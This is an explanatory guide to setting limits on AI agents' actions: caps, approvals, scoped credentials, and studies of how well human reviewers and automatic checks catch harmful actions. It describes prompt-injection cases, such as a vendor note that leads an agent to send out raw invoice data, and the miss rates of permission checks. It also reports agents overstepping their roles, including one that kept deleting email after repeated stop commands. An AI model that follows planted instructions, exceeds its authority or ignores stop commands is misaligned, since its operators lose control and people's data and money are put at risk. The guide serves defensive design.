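A company that raises an agent's payment limit from £5,000 to £50,000 needs a basis for choosing the figure. It also has to decide which actions need a person's approval and which the agent should never take. A single rule for the whole agent won't work, because a customer service agent might look up an order in one step and send money to a stranger in the next.

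An organisation can start by listing the actions the agent can take. It then rates each action by the worst effect it could have, how far that effect could be reversed, and whether untrusted text can influence the action. Based on these ratings, it decides whether to allow the action, cap it, require approval for it or forbid it.

### Listing the actions

The list should name actions rather than products. OpenAI points out that a single familiar service may let an agent search support tickets, change records, send messages outside the company and administer the service itself, and that these actions carry different risks. It recommends keeping an inventory that records each approved function, its expected effect and the agents that may use it.

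Writing the list can reveal actions that an agent has the access to take but not the authority. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) gives the example of a procurement agent that is supposed to suggest vendors but emails a supplier to ask for a quote. Anyone who had listed "email suppliers" would have had to decide whether the agent needed to do it. In a survey by the alliance, an industry body, 53% of organisations said their agents exceeded their permissions occasionally or sometimes, and only 8% said this never happened. These figures are hard to interpret, because an agent can't exceed a permission that a system enforces. Many of the cases were probably like the request for a quote, which the agent's access allowed even though it was outside the agent's role.

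An organisation can immediately rule out actions that the agent's task doesn't require. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from a non-profit foundation for software security, traces damaging actions to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. In one of its examples, an assistant similar to Meta's Email-Bot only has to summarise email, but it can also send messages because its connector includes that function. The developer could choose a connector that only reads mail, give the assistant read-only access to the mail service, or require the user to press "send" on every message. The first two remove nothing the user needs, because summarising email doesn't involve sending any.

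OWASP also advises against giving an agent an open-ended function where a narrow one would do. For example, an agent that has to save a file should get a function for writing files, not one that can run any command. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that OWASP calls the general principle "least agency", or granting only the autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires.

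### Rating the actions

Singapore's government uses similar criteria in a framework it launched in January 2026 for organisations that deploy agents, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA, which developed the framework, ties the risk of an agent's actions to their scope, their reversibility and the agent's autonomy. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* adds exposure to sensitive data, links to external data and the complexity of the task. Since an organisation is still deciding how much autonomy to allow, it makes sense to rate each action first as if nobody were checking it.

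Exposure to untrusted text needs its own rating because it affects how likely the worst effect is. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) observes that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. The company therefore has to consider what the agent may have read before it acts.

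Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads customers' messages and attachments, looks up their orders and decides what to pay. The shop's most expensive product costs $5,000. Its ratings might look like this:

| Action | Worst effect | Can the shop reverse it? | Can a customer's text influence it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a note to the case file | A misleading note | Yes | Yes | Allow |
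| Refund an order to the card that paid for it | Loses up to $5,000 | Seldom | Yes | Cap, with approval above the cap |
| Issue store credit | Loses up to $5,000 | Usually, until the customer spends it | Yes | Cap at a higher amount |
| Refund every buyer of a faulty product | Loses $1 million | Seldom | No, a manager starts the task | Require approval |
| Refund an order to a different account | Pays a thief up to $5,000 | Seldom | Yes | Forbid |
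| Export the customer list | Discloses every customer's details | No | Yes | Forbid |

The most the shop can lose is the same whether a refund goes to the original card or to a different account, but it treats the two differently because a thief has little reason to trigger a refund to somebody else's card. Some honest customers will have closed the card they used, so an employee needs to handle their refunds. Forbidding an action means the agent has no function for it, whereas requiring approval lets the agent prepare the refund for a person to release.

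The shop could reasonably make other choices. If it had no staff to deal with closed cards, it might let the agent prepare those refunds for approval. The ratings also don't determine the cap, which depends on what a review costs and what it prevents.

### When does a review pay for itself?

Suppose a review costs $1, or two minutes of an employee's time at $30 an hour. The shop can compare this with the loss that the review would prevent, using five quantities:

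- k is the cost of one review, which should include any delay and any good refunds that the reviewer wrongly refuses.
- p is the chance that the action is harmful.
- L is the loss if it is.
- r is the share of that loss the shop could recover afterwards.
- c is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer catches.

Without a review, the shop loses p × (1 − r) × L on an average action. A reviewer who catches a share c of the harmful actions prevents that share of the loss. The review therefore pays when

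k < c × p × (1 − r) × L

Suppose k = $1, c = 0.5, p = 1 in 10,000 and r = 0. These values are illustrative, not measured. On a $5,000 refund, a review prevents an average loss of 0.5 × 0.0001 × $5,000 = $0.25, which is less than the $1 it costs. On the $1 million refund to every buyer of a faulty product, it prevents an average loss of $50, so even a more careful review would be worthwhile if it cost less than that. The $1 review breaks even at a potential loss of $20,000.

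The break-even point is higher when losses can be recovered. If the shop could cancel 90% of any store credit it issued by mistake, r would be 0.9 and a review would be worth its cost only above $200,000. This is why store credit has a higher cap than a card refund in the table.

### How a spending cap changes the answer

A cap reduces L even if nobody spots the harmful action. If the payment system blocks any batch of refunds above $5,000, the value of reviewing one batch falls from $50 to $0.25, and the review is no longer worth its cost. As with the invoice agent's payments, the shop also needs a cap on the total, or the agent could send 200 batches of $5,000. The shop then needs another way to make the full refund when a product really is faulty, such as a manager lifting the cap for that task.

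A cap on individual refunds can save most of the reviewing. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 requests a month, of which 9,500 are for $200 or less and average $40. Reviewing all of them would cost $10,000 a month, and reviewing only those above $200 would cost $500. Even if 1% of the small refunds were harmful, which is 100 times the rate assumed above, reviewing them would cost $9,500 and prevent only $1,900 in losses, so the shop would do better to accept those losses.

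OWASP is more cautious about limits on how many actions an agent can take in a given time, which it lists among the measures that reduce damage but don't prevent it. That is correct, since a daily limit doesn't stop the first bad refund. Whether that matters depends on the action. The shop can afford a few bad $40 refunds, but a limit of one export a day wouldn't protect the customer list, because the first export discloses everything.

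### The chance of harm is unknown

The least reliable input is p. A new deployment has no record from which to estimate it, and small changes in p can reverse the answer. The shop can instead work out how high p would have to be for a review to be worthwhile. The table keeps the other inputs the same.

| Loss if the action is harmful | Value of a review if p is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of harm above which a $1 review pays |
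|---|---|---|
| $200 | $0.01 | 1 in 100 |
| $5,000 | $0.25 | 1 in 2,500 |
| $1 million | $50 | 1 in 500,000 |

The shop can answer that question more easily than it can estimate p. For a $5,000 refund, the decision changes if the original estimate is only four times too low, which would mean one bad refund in 2,500. The shop can't confidently rule out that rate, because the requests come from people who gain by lying, so it should review these refunds after all.

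A clean record can justify a cap, but a higher cap needs a much longer record. If the agent handles 300 refunds without a harmful one, and the cases are independent, the shop can be 95% confident that p is below 1%. That supports a cap of about $200. To justify a cap of $20,000, the shop would have to show that p is below 1 in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 clean refunds. Fraud attempts would also have to be as common among those refunds as among the ones the agent handles later.

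*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security by a different team from Progent's, argues that nobody can quantify the risk beforehand. It proves that no program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever attempt a forbidden action. The proof uses a hypothetical agent that deletes a system if, and only if, some other program finishes running. A perfect checker of agents could therefore be used to determine whether any program will ever finish, which no general method can do.

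The proof does not fully support the conclusion. It rules out certainty about every agent on every input, but the shop only needs a rough estimate of how often one agent fails at one job. A payment system can also refuse a forbidden refund without predicting whether the agent will request it.

### Attackers, repeated failures and other people's losses

An attacker can raise p, the chance of harm. If fraudsters find a message that reliably persuades the agent to pay, p is close to 1 for their requests, whatever the average was before. They will also ask for amounts just below the cap. The shop should estimate how much they could take before someone notices. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 58% of organisations said that detecting and responding to an incident involving an agent took five hours or more. At one fraudulent $200 refund a minute, the shop would lose $60,000 in five hours.

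A daily cap would limit this loss. The shop's small refunds average about $12,700 a day, so a cap of $15,000 would leave room for normal business and stop the agent well before losses reached $60,000. On unusually busy days, though, genuine customers would have to wait for an employee. A lower cap would protect better but interrupt the agent more often.

Failures can also come all at once. Suppose 1% of the small refunds go wrong, at $40 each. If the failures are independent, the shop loses about $3,800 every month. Suppose instead that nothing goes wrong in 99 months out of 100, but in the other month a faulty update makes the agent pay all 9,500 refunds twice. The average loss is the same, but the shop loses $380,000 in one month, possibly after years of perfect results. Splitting the work among 20 agents doesn't spread the risk if they all use the same model and payment connector.

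The formula leaves this out because it values each review separately. A reviewer who finds one duplicate payment can stop the agent and prevent thousands more. If the shop checked one small refund in 50, at a cost of $190 a month, and the reviewer caught half of the duplicates in the sample, the reviewer would catch the first one after about 100 duplicates on average, or $4,000. The daily cap would work here too, because double payments would push the total past $15,000 on a typical day. Sampling is more useful for errors that don't change the total much.

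An action that is harmless once can cause harm when an agent repeats it quickly. In December 2025, many users of the Doubao AI Phone reportedly had their accounts frozen on services such as WeChat and Alipay. In Shi and colleagues' reconstruction of the incident, the phone's agent was trying to buy scarce tickets and tapped the screen faster than a person could, so the services took it for a bot. The users had asked for the tickets, and the agent had permission to tap. Rating a single tap would not have revealed the problem, so an organisation has to rate an action at the speed and volume the agent could reach.

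Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security, quoted by the software security company ReversingLabs, says one request can set off hundreds of operations if an agent keeps retrying a failed step. Cohen recommends budgets for each user and session, limits on steps and tool calls, and automatic cut-offs.

The formula also depends on whose losses the company counts. Suppose the refund agent tells a caller a customer's new address, and the caller is a violent former partner. The shop might expect to pay $500 in compensation, which would make a review look like a waste of money. Including the customer's loss in L would be fairer, but there is no sensible figure for it. The shop should instead treat some outcomes as unacceptable whatever the formula's result, and remove the agent's means of causing them. Here it could leave the delivery address out of the order details the agent sees.

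### Authority for one task at a time

Even careful ratings can fail if an agent has a permanent login. If the refund agent's login works for every order, an instruction in one customer's message could trigger a refund on another customer's order. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists identity and privilege abuse among its ten risks and describes leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope.

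OpenAI recommends giving an agent authority for one task at a time. When the task starts, the system issues a token, a digital pass that identifies the agent, the person or system that started the task, and what the task permits. The agent's software exchanges this token for a narrower credential that soon expires and works for only one system and one kind of action.

For a complaint about a $60 kettle, the credential might allow one refund of up to $60, on that order, to the card used to buy it, within 15 minutes. An instruction to refund a different order would fail. If the customer turned out to have bought two kettles, the agent would have to pause and request a new grant. OpenAI prefers temporary grants like this to permanently widening access, and wants the system to reassess the task afterwards.

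Short-lived credentials also reduce, but don't eliminate, the harm a thief can do with them. OpenAI warns that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations. A credential the agent has already passed to another service may still work after the agent stops, and revoking the credential doesn't halt work already under way. A shop that finds duplicate refunds has to stop the agent, revoke its authority and check that no more payments are going out.

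OpenAI also advises placing each limit as close as possible to the effect it controls. For refunds, that means putting the $200 cap in the payment system, not only in the refund agent's own software, so that it also applies to any other agent the shop later connects to that system. OpenAI accepts that a model can help by reviewing proposed actions and flagging doubtful ones, but says such advice should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

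None of this prevents fraud within the task, such as a customer falsely claiming that the kettle never arrived, because the credential allows exactly that refund. The task also has to be defined correctly. If the agent writes its own permissions after reading the customer's message, an instruction planted in that message could widen them. A safer design would take the order number from the customer's logged-in account and the maximum refund from the order record.

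OpenAI's guide has no figures on how many harmful actions these measures prevent or how many legitimate ones they block. When a limit blocks a task, OpenAI recommends telling operators which limit it was and what evidence would justify an exception.

### Should the limits change as the agent works?

OWASP mainly recommends limits that don't change with what the agent reads. It tells developers to have the systems an agent acts on check every request against a policy, rather than let a model decide whether an action is allowed. It reserves human approval for high-impact actions.

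Excessive agency rose from sixth to third in OWASP's August 2026 list of the main risks in applications built on language models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). ReversingLabs explains that a vote among practitioners counts for three-quarters of the ranking and incident records for one-quarter. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the vote and the incidents agreed most clearly on excessive agency. This agreement is some evidence that excessive agency causes real damage, but the ranking doesn't test whether OWASP's remedies work.

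Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the emphasis on control. He told ReversingLabs that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because it generates new behaviour each time it runs. He said companies should concentrate on detecting failures quickly and correcting their causes. This is a good argument for sampling small refunds instead of approving each one. It is much weaker for the customer list, since detecting the export quickly would not make the data private again. It also doesn't count against caps, because a payment system can enforce them without knowing how the agent will behave.

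Shi and colleagues propose limits that change as the agent works. They divide a trust score by a risk score:

safety margin = trust ÷ risk

The trust score is the product of five values between 0 and 1, for the source of the information, the model's confidence, the consistency of its reasoning, the source of the tool and the safety of what the tool returns. The risk score is the highest of three ratings, for the confidentiality of the data, how irreversible the action is and how widely its effects could spread. The system allows the action if the margin is above an upper threshold, blocks it if the margin is below a lower threshold, and asks a person if the margin is in between.

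The refund agent shows how this differs from a fixed rule. Suppose, using invented values, that the thresholds are 1 and 1.5, and that the agent's trust score starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.4 when it opens a customer's attachment.

| Action | Risk | Before the attachment | After the attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 to the original card | 0.3 | 3.0, allow | 1.33, ask a person |
| Refund $40 to a different account | 0.9 | 1.0, ask a person | 0.44, refuse |

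OWASP's fixed limits would treat each refund the same before and after the attachment. Shi and colleagues' rule restricts the agent more when someone is most likely to have manipulated it. The rule resembles Meta's switch, in which an agent loses its internet connection before it accesses private data, but it restricts the agent gradually.

The rule can be stricter than it looks. Five trust values of 0.9 multiply to only 0.59, so with an upper threshold of 1.5, the agent could act alone only when the risk was 0.39 or less. Because trust can't exceed 1, an action with a risk of 1 can't have a margin above 1. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, an advertisement contains a hidden instruction for an agent to transfer money. The margin is 0.027 against a threshold of 1.5, but even a perfectly trusted request from the user would fall short.

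In the same example, a margin of 0.027 should lead to a refusal under the rule, but the system that Shi and colleagues describe asks the user whether to proceed. The user might say yes without reading the warning, whereas a refusal would stop the action.

Shi and colleagues chose the scores in their examples themselves, and they didn't measure how many attacks the rule would stop or how much legitimate work it would interrupt. They present the framework as a way to organise existing research, not as a rigid guide, and acknowledge that an attacker might be able to fake a model's confidence. The rule also leaves out the cost of a review, so it could send a person thousands of $40 refunds that aren't worth two minutes of review each.

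A company could keep the main idea without the scores. Software can reliably record whether an agent has opened a document from outside the company, and the payment system could then lower the cap for the rest of that session. This would suit the agent in an accounts team that works mostly from internal records and occasionally opens a stranger's file. It would be less useful for the refund agent, which reads a customer's message at the start of almost every task and would spend nearly all its time under the lower cap.

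## Does asking a person to approve each action make an agent safer?

The refund shop's calculation assumed that a reviewer catches half of the harmful refunds. In recent studies, people asked to approve an agent's actions caught between about one in seven and three in four of the harmful ones. They did worst in the study where dangerous requests were rare, as they usually are at work.

### Approval fatigue

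Approval fatigue sets in when people see so many requests that they stop examining them. For example, a clerk who has approved 300 correct payments in a row may approve a forged one without reading it.

People watch a machine less closely once it has proved reliable, a related and older problem called automation complacency. HackerNoon's *The Oversight Fatigue Problem* traces human checkpoints to fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where a trained operator with full instruments had to step in only occasionally. The article also cites a 2025 review of 35 studies of people working with AI advice, in which the most consistent result was that people agreed with the AI when it was wrong. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, cite earlier research showing that few people read or understand the permissions an app requests, and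 that people tend to accept familiar-looking consent boxes without much thought.

Agents may be harder to supervise than older machines. In a paper covered by the Polish science site Kopalnia Wiedzy (*Jak ludzie kontrolują AI?*), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi point out that the reviewer has to reconstruct a process she did not carry out, which can take more effort than doing part of the work herself. A tired reviewer may rely instead on signs such as fluent wording or the presence of sources. She also gets less practice at the task while the agent is doing well, but still needs expert judgement when a rare, difficult case arrives.

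An approval prompt sometimes doesn't give the user enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports fall into both groups). An uninformative prompt may, for example, name a set-up script without showing what the script will do. Because the reports only cover cases where damage occurred, they can't show how often prompts prevented it.

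Fatigue also makes an approval record hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people who keep approving may be acting out of habit or a need to keep moving, rather than because they trust the agent more. A manager who sees that the clerk approved 2,000 payments in a row can't tell whether the clerk checked them.

### What a 97% approval rate means

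Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. In March it had reported 93%. Anthropic accepts that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but believes the high rate suggests that many people are approving them without thinking.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of how well a reviewer judges actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, and one who approves only 97% is refusing many harmless actions. Telling good reviewers from bad ones requires knowing which actions they refused.

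Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so the same people evidently do push back on some questions. But a user can reject a safe plan because she would rather build the software another way, and she seldom has reason for such a preference about a single command. A difference in attention therefore doesn't fully explain the gap between 3% and 39%.

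### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it knew which commands were dangerous. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran.

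The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic permission check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many times the two disagreed, and the rest of this table is calculated from these figures by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
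| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the automatic check to approve every command would have stopped 943 of the dangerous commands, or 89.6%. That is only six more than the automatic check would have stopped alone.

People also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who clicked quickly may have reached 50 prompts more often, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the command appeared.

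Fatigue within the session also can't explain most of the failures, because the testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even near the start. They may have already been in the habit of approving prompts, or not recognised the danger, or not cared what happened to a test environment. The remedy depends on the cause, since fewer prompts would help someone who is tired but would do little for someone who can't understand the command.

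### How much does the tester study prove?

The study is good evidence that people who click through prompts with nothing at stake provide little protection. It is much weaker evidence about an engineer looking after her own company's database, who would lose something if a harmful command ran and who knows which tables matter.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the average could also hide large differences between people. Everyone might catch about one dangerous command in seven, or one person in seven might catch nearly all of them and the rest none. In the second case, a company could do much better by choosing its reviewers carefully.

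Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. By 12 November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers and the check wrongly blocked in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

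Willison, who has criticised security products that catch only 95% of attacks, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. He notes that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation, particularly of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

In March Anthropic wrote that moving to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. In August it still recommended that people personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

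Anthropic's second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of these sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and accounting for the missing totals could reverse the result. As an invented example, if there were 100,000 sessions of each kind and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions, then 63 manual sessions would contain serious harm, compared with 72 in auto mode. Auto mode was also optional at the time, so self-selection could affect the comparison.

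### Independent studies of human approval

Two smaller studies by outside researchers found that people caught many more harmful actions than Anthropic's testers did, but neither study repeated Anthropic's experiment.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Seven of them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was away, went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who had to approve or reject each action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond those tasks.

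That figure may be too low. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 30 of 34 participants allowed it, probably because they thought it was a good idea. Excluding that call, participants blocked 68% of the actions. A user who knowingly agrees to an extra action authorises it, so not all of these approvals were mistakes. It is harder to see why about a third of the participants let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

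For another group, a model screened the actions first. It allowed eight harmless ones and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants still approved 46% of the actions that went too far. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with eight seconds in the group that had to approve everything, but blocked slightly fewer of the seven. In a session this short, cutting the number of prompts did not lead to better decisions.

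Yan's third group could write rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, the share of overreaching actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to approve each action. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a company can't rely on its reviewers' confidence to tell whether a system protects them.

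Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better approval prompt would help. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor only the summary totals. An instruction planted in a vendor's note causes the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is on the approved list and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer can only see the problem if she knows what went into the file.

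Eighty volunteers, 20 assigned to each of four designs, each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. The first design showed a short description of the agent's next action. The second added the action's exact details, and the third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant events and stated the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

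People approved 55% of the harmful requests with the simplest prompt, 43% with the exact details, 33% with the log and 24% with the consequence. The drop from log to consequence could be chance, because the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point drop to a 3.8-point rise. In this study, giving people more information mattered more than how it was arranged.

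The better prompt slowed approvals and blocked some legitimate work. The median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, so the clerk's 40 daily approvals would take 22 minutes instead of 11. People also refused 14% of the harmless requests, compared with 8% under the simplest prompt. The statement in the prompt is accurate only if the software works out the consequence correctly. In a separate test, that software detected 89% of violations, and a reviewer would not have seen a warning about the rest.

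| Study | Reviewers | Harmful requests | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, simplest prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval for every action | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence shown | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

The studies used different people and tasks, so the table can't show why their results differ. But in the two smaller studies, 39% to 50% of the requests were harmful, and anyone who noticed two or three would start looking for more. A clerk who sees one forged invoice in 2,000 gets no such warning. So the higher figures probably overstate how well people catch harmful requests in everyday work, while Anthropic's figure may understate how well reviewers do when they care about the outcome.

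### False alarms and misses

An automatic check can make two kinds of error. It can block a safe action, which is a false alarm, or allow a dangerous one, which is a miss. Making a check stricter usually reduces misses and increases false alarms.

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode in March 2026. The deployed check blocked 0.4% of safe actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. Its first stage is a stricter filter, which on its own would block 8.5% of safe actions and miss 6.6% of dangerous ones. At these rates, if an agent took 10,000 actions and ten were dangerous, the deployed check would block about 40 safe actions and miss about two dangerous ones, while the first filter alone would block about 850 safe actions and miss about one dangerous one.

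| | Safe actions wrongly blocked | Dangerous actions missed | All blocked actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed check | 40 | 1.7 | 48 |
| First filter alone | 849 | 0.66 | 858 |

The first filter alone would catch about one more dangerous action but raise about 809 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the agent can do. A bank might accept that many extra false alarms for payments, but they would be far too many for an agent that edits a draft website.

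Even with the deployed check, about five out of six blocked actions are safe, because dangerous ones are so rare. With the first filter alone, only about one in 92 blocked actions would be dangerous. A person who reviewed every block would usually find nothing wrong, so a company that uses an automatic check to decide when to ask a person can bring approval fatigue back. Anthropic reduces this problem by telling the agent to look for a safer way to continue after a block. The agent usually finds one or asks the user for permission, so a false alarm often causes only one retry. Claude Code returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

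The miss rates are much less certain than the false-alarm rate. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, but measured misses on only 52 real dangerous actions. A 17% miss rate is nine of those 52, and a sample that small is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The deployed check and the first filter differ by only about five of the 52 actions. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

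In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some work has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the work's history. People can make the same mistake, but the person who wrote the request at least knows what she meant.

Outside researchers found a much higher miss rate when they tested auto mode's check on deliberately ambiguous requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 such requests. One asked the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also held similar jobs the user had not authorised it to touch. The check allowed 115 of 142 unsafe actions (81%) and blocked 19.8% of safe ones. These figures include some actions of a kind the check does not review. Among the actions it did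 review, it allowed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode, compared with 29.7% with no check.

Ji and colleagues say their 81% is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also tested the version available in the spring, and Anthropic has strengthened the check since. In a later exercise, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the check with synthetic examples, and Anthropic used some of the results to improve it. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. A deployer can't assume any of these rates applies to its own agent, but it can use the broader finding that the check does better on flagrantly dangerous commands than on ordinary requests whose scope is unclear. Ji and colleagues didn't test people on the same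 requests, so it is unknown whether a human reviewer would have done better.

### Approving plans, interrupting and reviewing afterwards

A person can also supervise an agent before it starts, while it works or after it has finished.

Approving a plan lets the reviewer judge the combined effect of its steps. Huang (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that users authorise a task, but the agent's software asks them to approve single operations, and the harm comes from the combined result. A record might contain 47 approvals without showing what the approved operations do together. With a plan, the clerk can see that the invoice agent is going to email raw records to the auditor, and can remove that step.

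But a plan can't account for what the agent has not yet read. In the auditor example, the planted instruction reached the agent halfway through the task, after a reviewer would have approved a good plan. The approved plan would have limited the agent only if software stopped it from adding steps, which works best for predictable tasks. The 39% rejection rate doesn't show that plan reviews prevent harm either, because Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were dangerous.

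Interrupting an agent when needed, instead of approving each action, suits people who know what its normal work looks like. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. That is plausible, but 32% of interruptions were to supply missing context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures don't show how many dangerous actions people stopped in time.

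An interruption also has to actually stop the agent. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who let the agent OpenClaw sort her email. When it started deleting messages in bulk, she used her phone to tell it repeatedly to stop, but it carried on until she shut down the process by hand. A dependable stop has to be enforced from outside the agent, and someone has to be watching when it is needed, which the engineer whose agent works from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. can't do because he or she is asleep.

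Reviewing afterwards takes the least time, because one person can look at a whole night's work together. It is reasonable for changes to unreleased code, but not for irreversible actions. The reviewer also depends on the record of what the agent did. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an executive at Extreme Networks imagines an agent that repairs a network at 4 a.m. and makes three other changes on the way. The morning's log shows that the fault is gone but doesn't flag those changes, so the reviewer moves on. The case is hypothetical and the executive's company sells network products, but something similar happened in the Medicare breach, where OpenAI held the records for weeks before anybody recognised what was in them.

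### Should approval be mandatory?

At a conference in Washington in October 2026, Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, said that a human "has always to be in the loop" (MeriTalk, 2026). At the same conference, Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would have agents do the work and report back, while restricting their privileges and monitoring them continuously (MeriTalk, 2026).

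Phogat and Rojas may disagree more in wording than in substance. Phogat is not quoted as wanting a person to approve each action, and someone who sets the task and can stop the agent is arguably in the loop. If he did mean every action, the arithmetic supports Rojas. HackerNoon gives the example of 50 agents that each make 20 tool calls an hour. Sending just a tenth of those calls to a person produces 100 requests an hour, enough to occupy more than three full-time reviewers. An agency could hire them, but their attention would likely fade if they spent all day approving requests.

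Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action. It argues that they would add friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". Anthropic also has a commercial interest in opposing such rules, which would make its products slower and less attractive. Its strongest evidence is its own tester study, and independent studies found that human reviewers did better. But even the best group in those studies let through about a quarter of the harmful requests, under conditions that made such requests unusually easy to expect. A law requiring approval for every action would mostly produce routine prompts.

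The case for requiring approval is much stronger when it is limited to a few serious actions. A manager at Yubico, which makes security keys, argues in TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* that agents should act alone in most cases but need cryptographic proof of a person's approval when the stakes are high. Such proof would stop an attacker who has taken over an agent from approving its requests, and it would settle who was responsible. It would not show that the person had read the request, because people can tap a security key as absent-mindedly as they click a button.

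Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose making approvers state their reasons or assumptions before approving any non-trivial action. Kopalnia Wiedzy reports no test of the idea. People could put up with this twice a week, but not 40 times a day. An accounts department, for example, could let its invoice agent pay verified suppliers within a daily cap and require approval only when a supplier's bank details change. Before approving, the clerk would have to ring the supplier on a number the company already had and write down who confirmed the new account.

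## When should an agent be given more autonomy?

Staged autonomy means giving an agent more freedom step by step as evidence accumulates, and reducing that freedom after failures or changes. For example, an accounts department might let its invoice agent pay verified suppliers within a daily cap. The department may later want to raise the cap or let the agent run overnight, but it also needs to know what would make it withdraw that freedom.

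### From suggestions to unattended work

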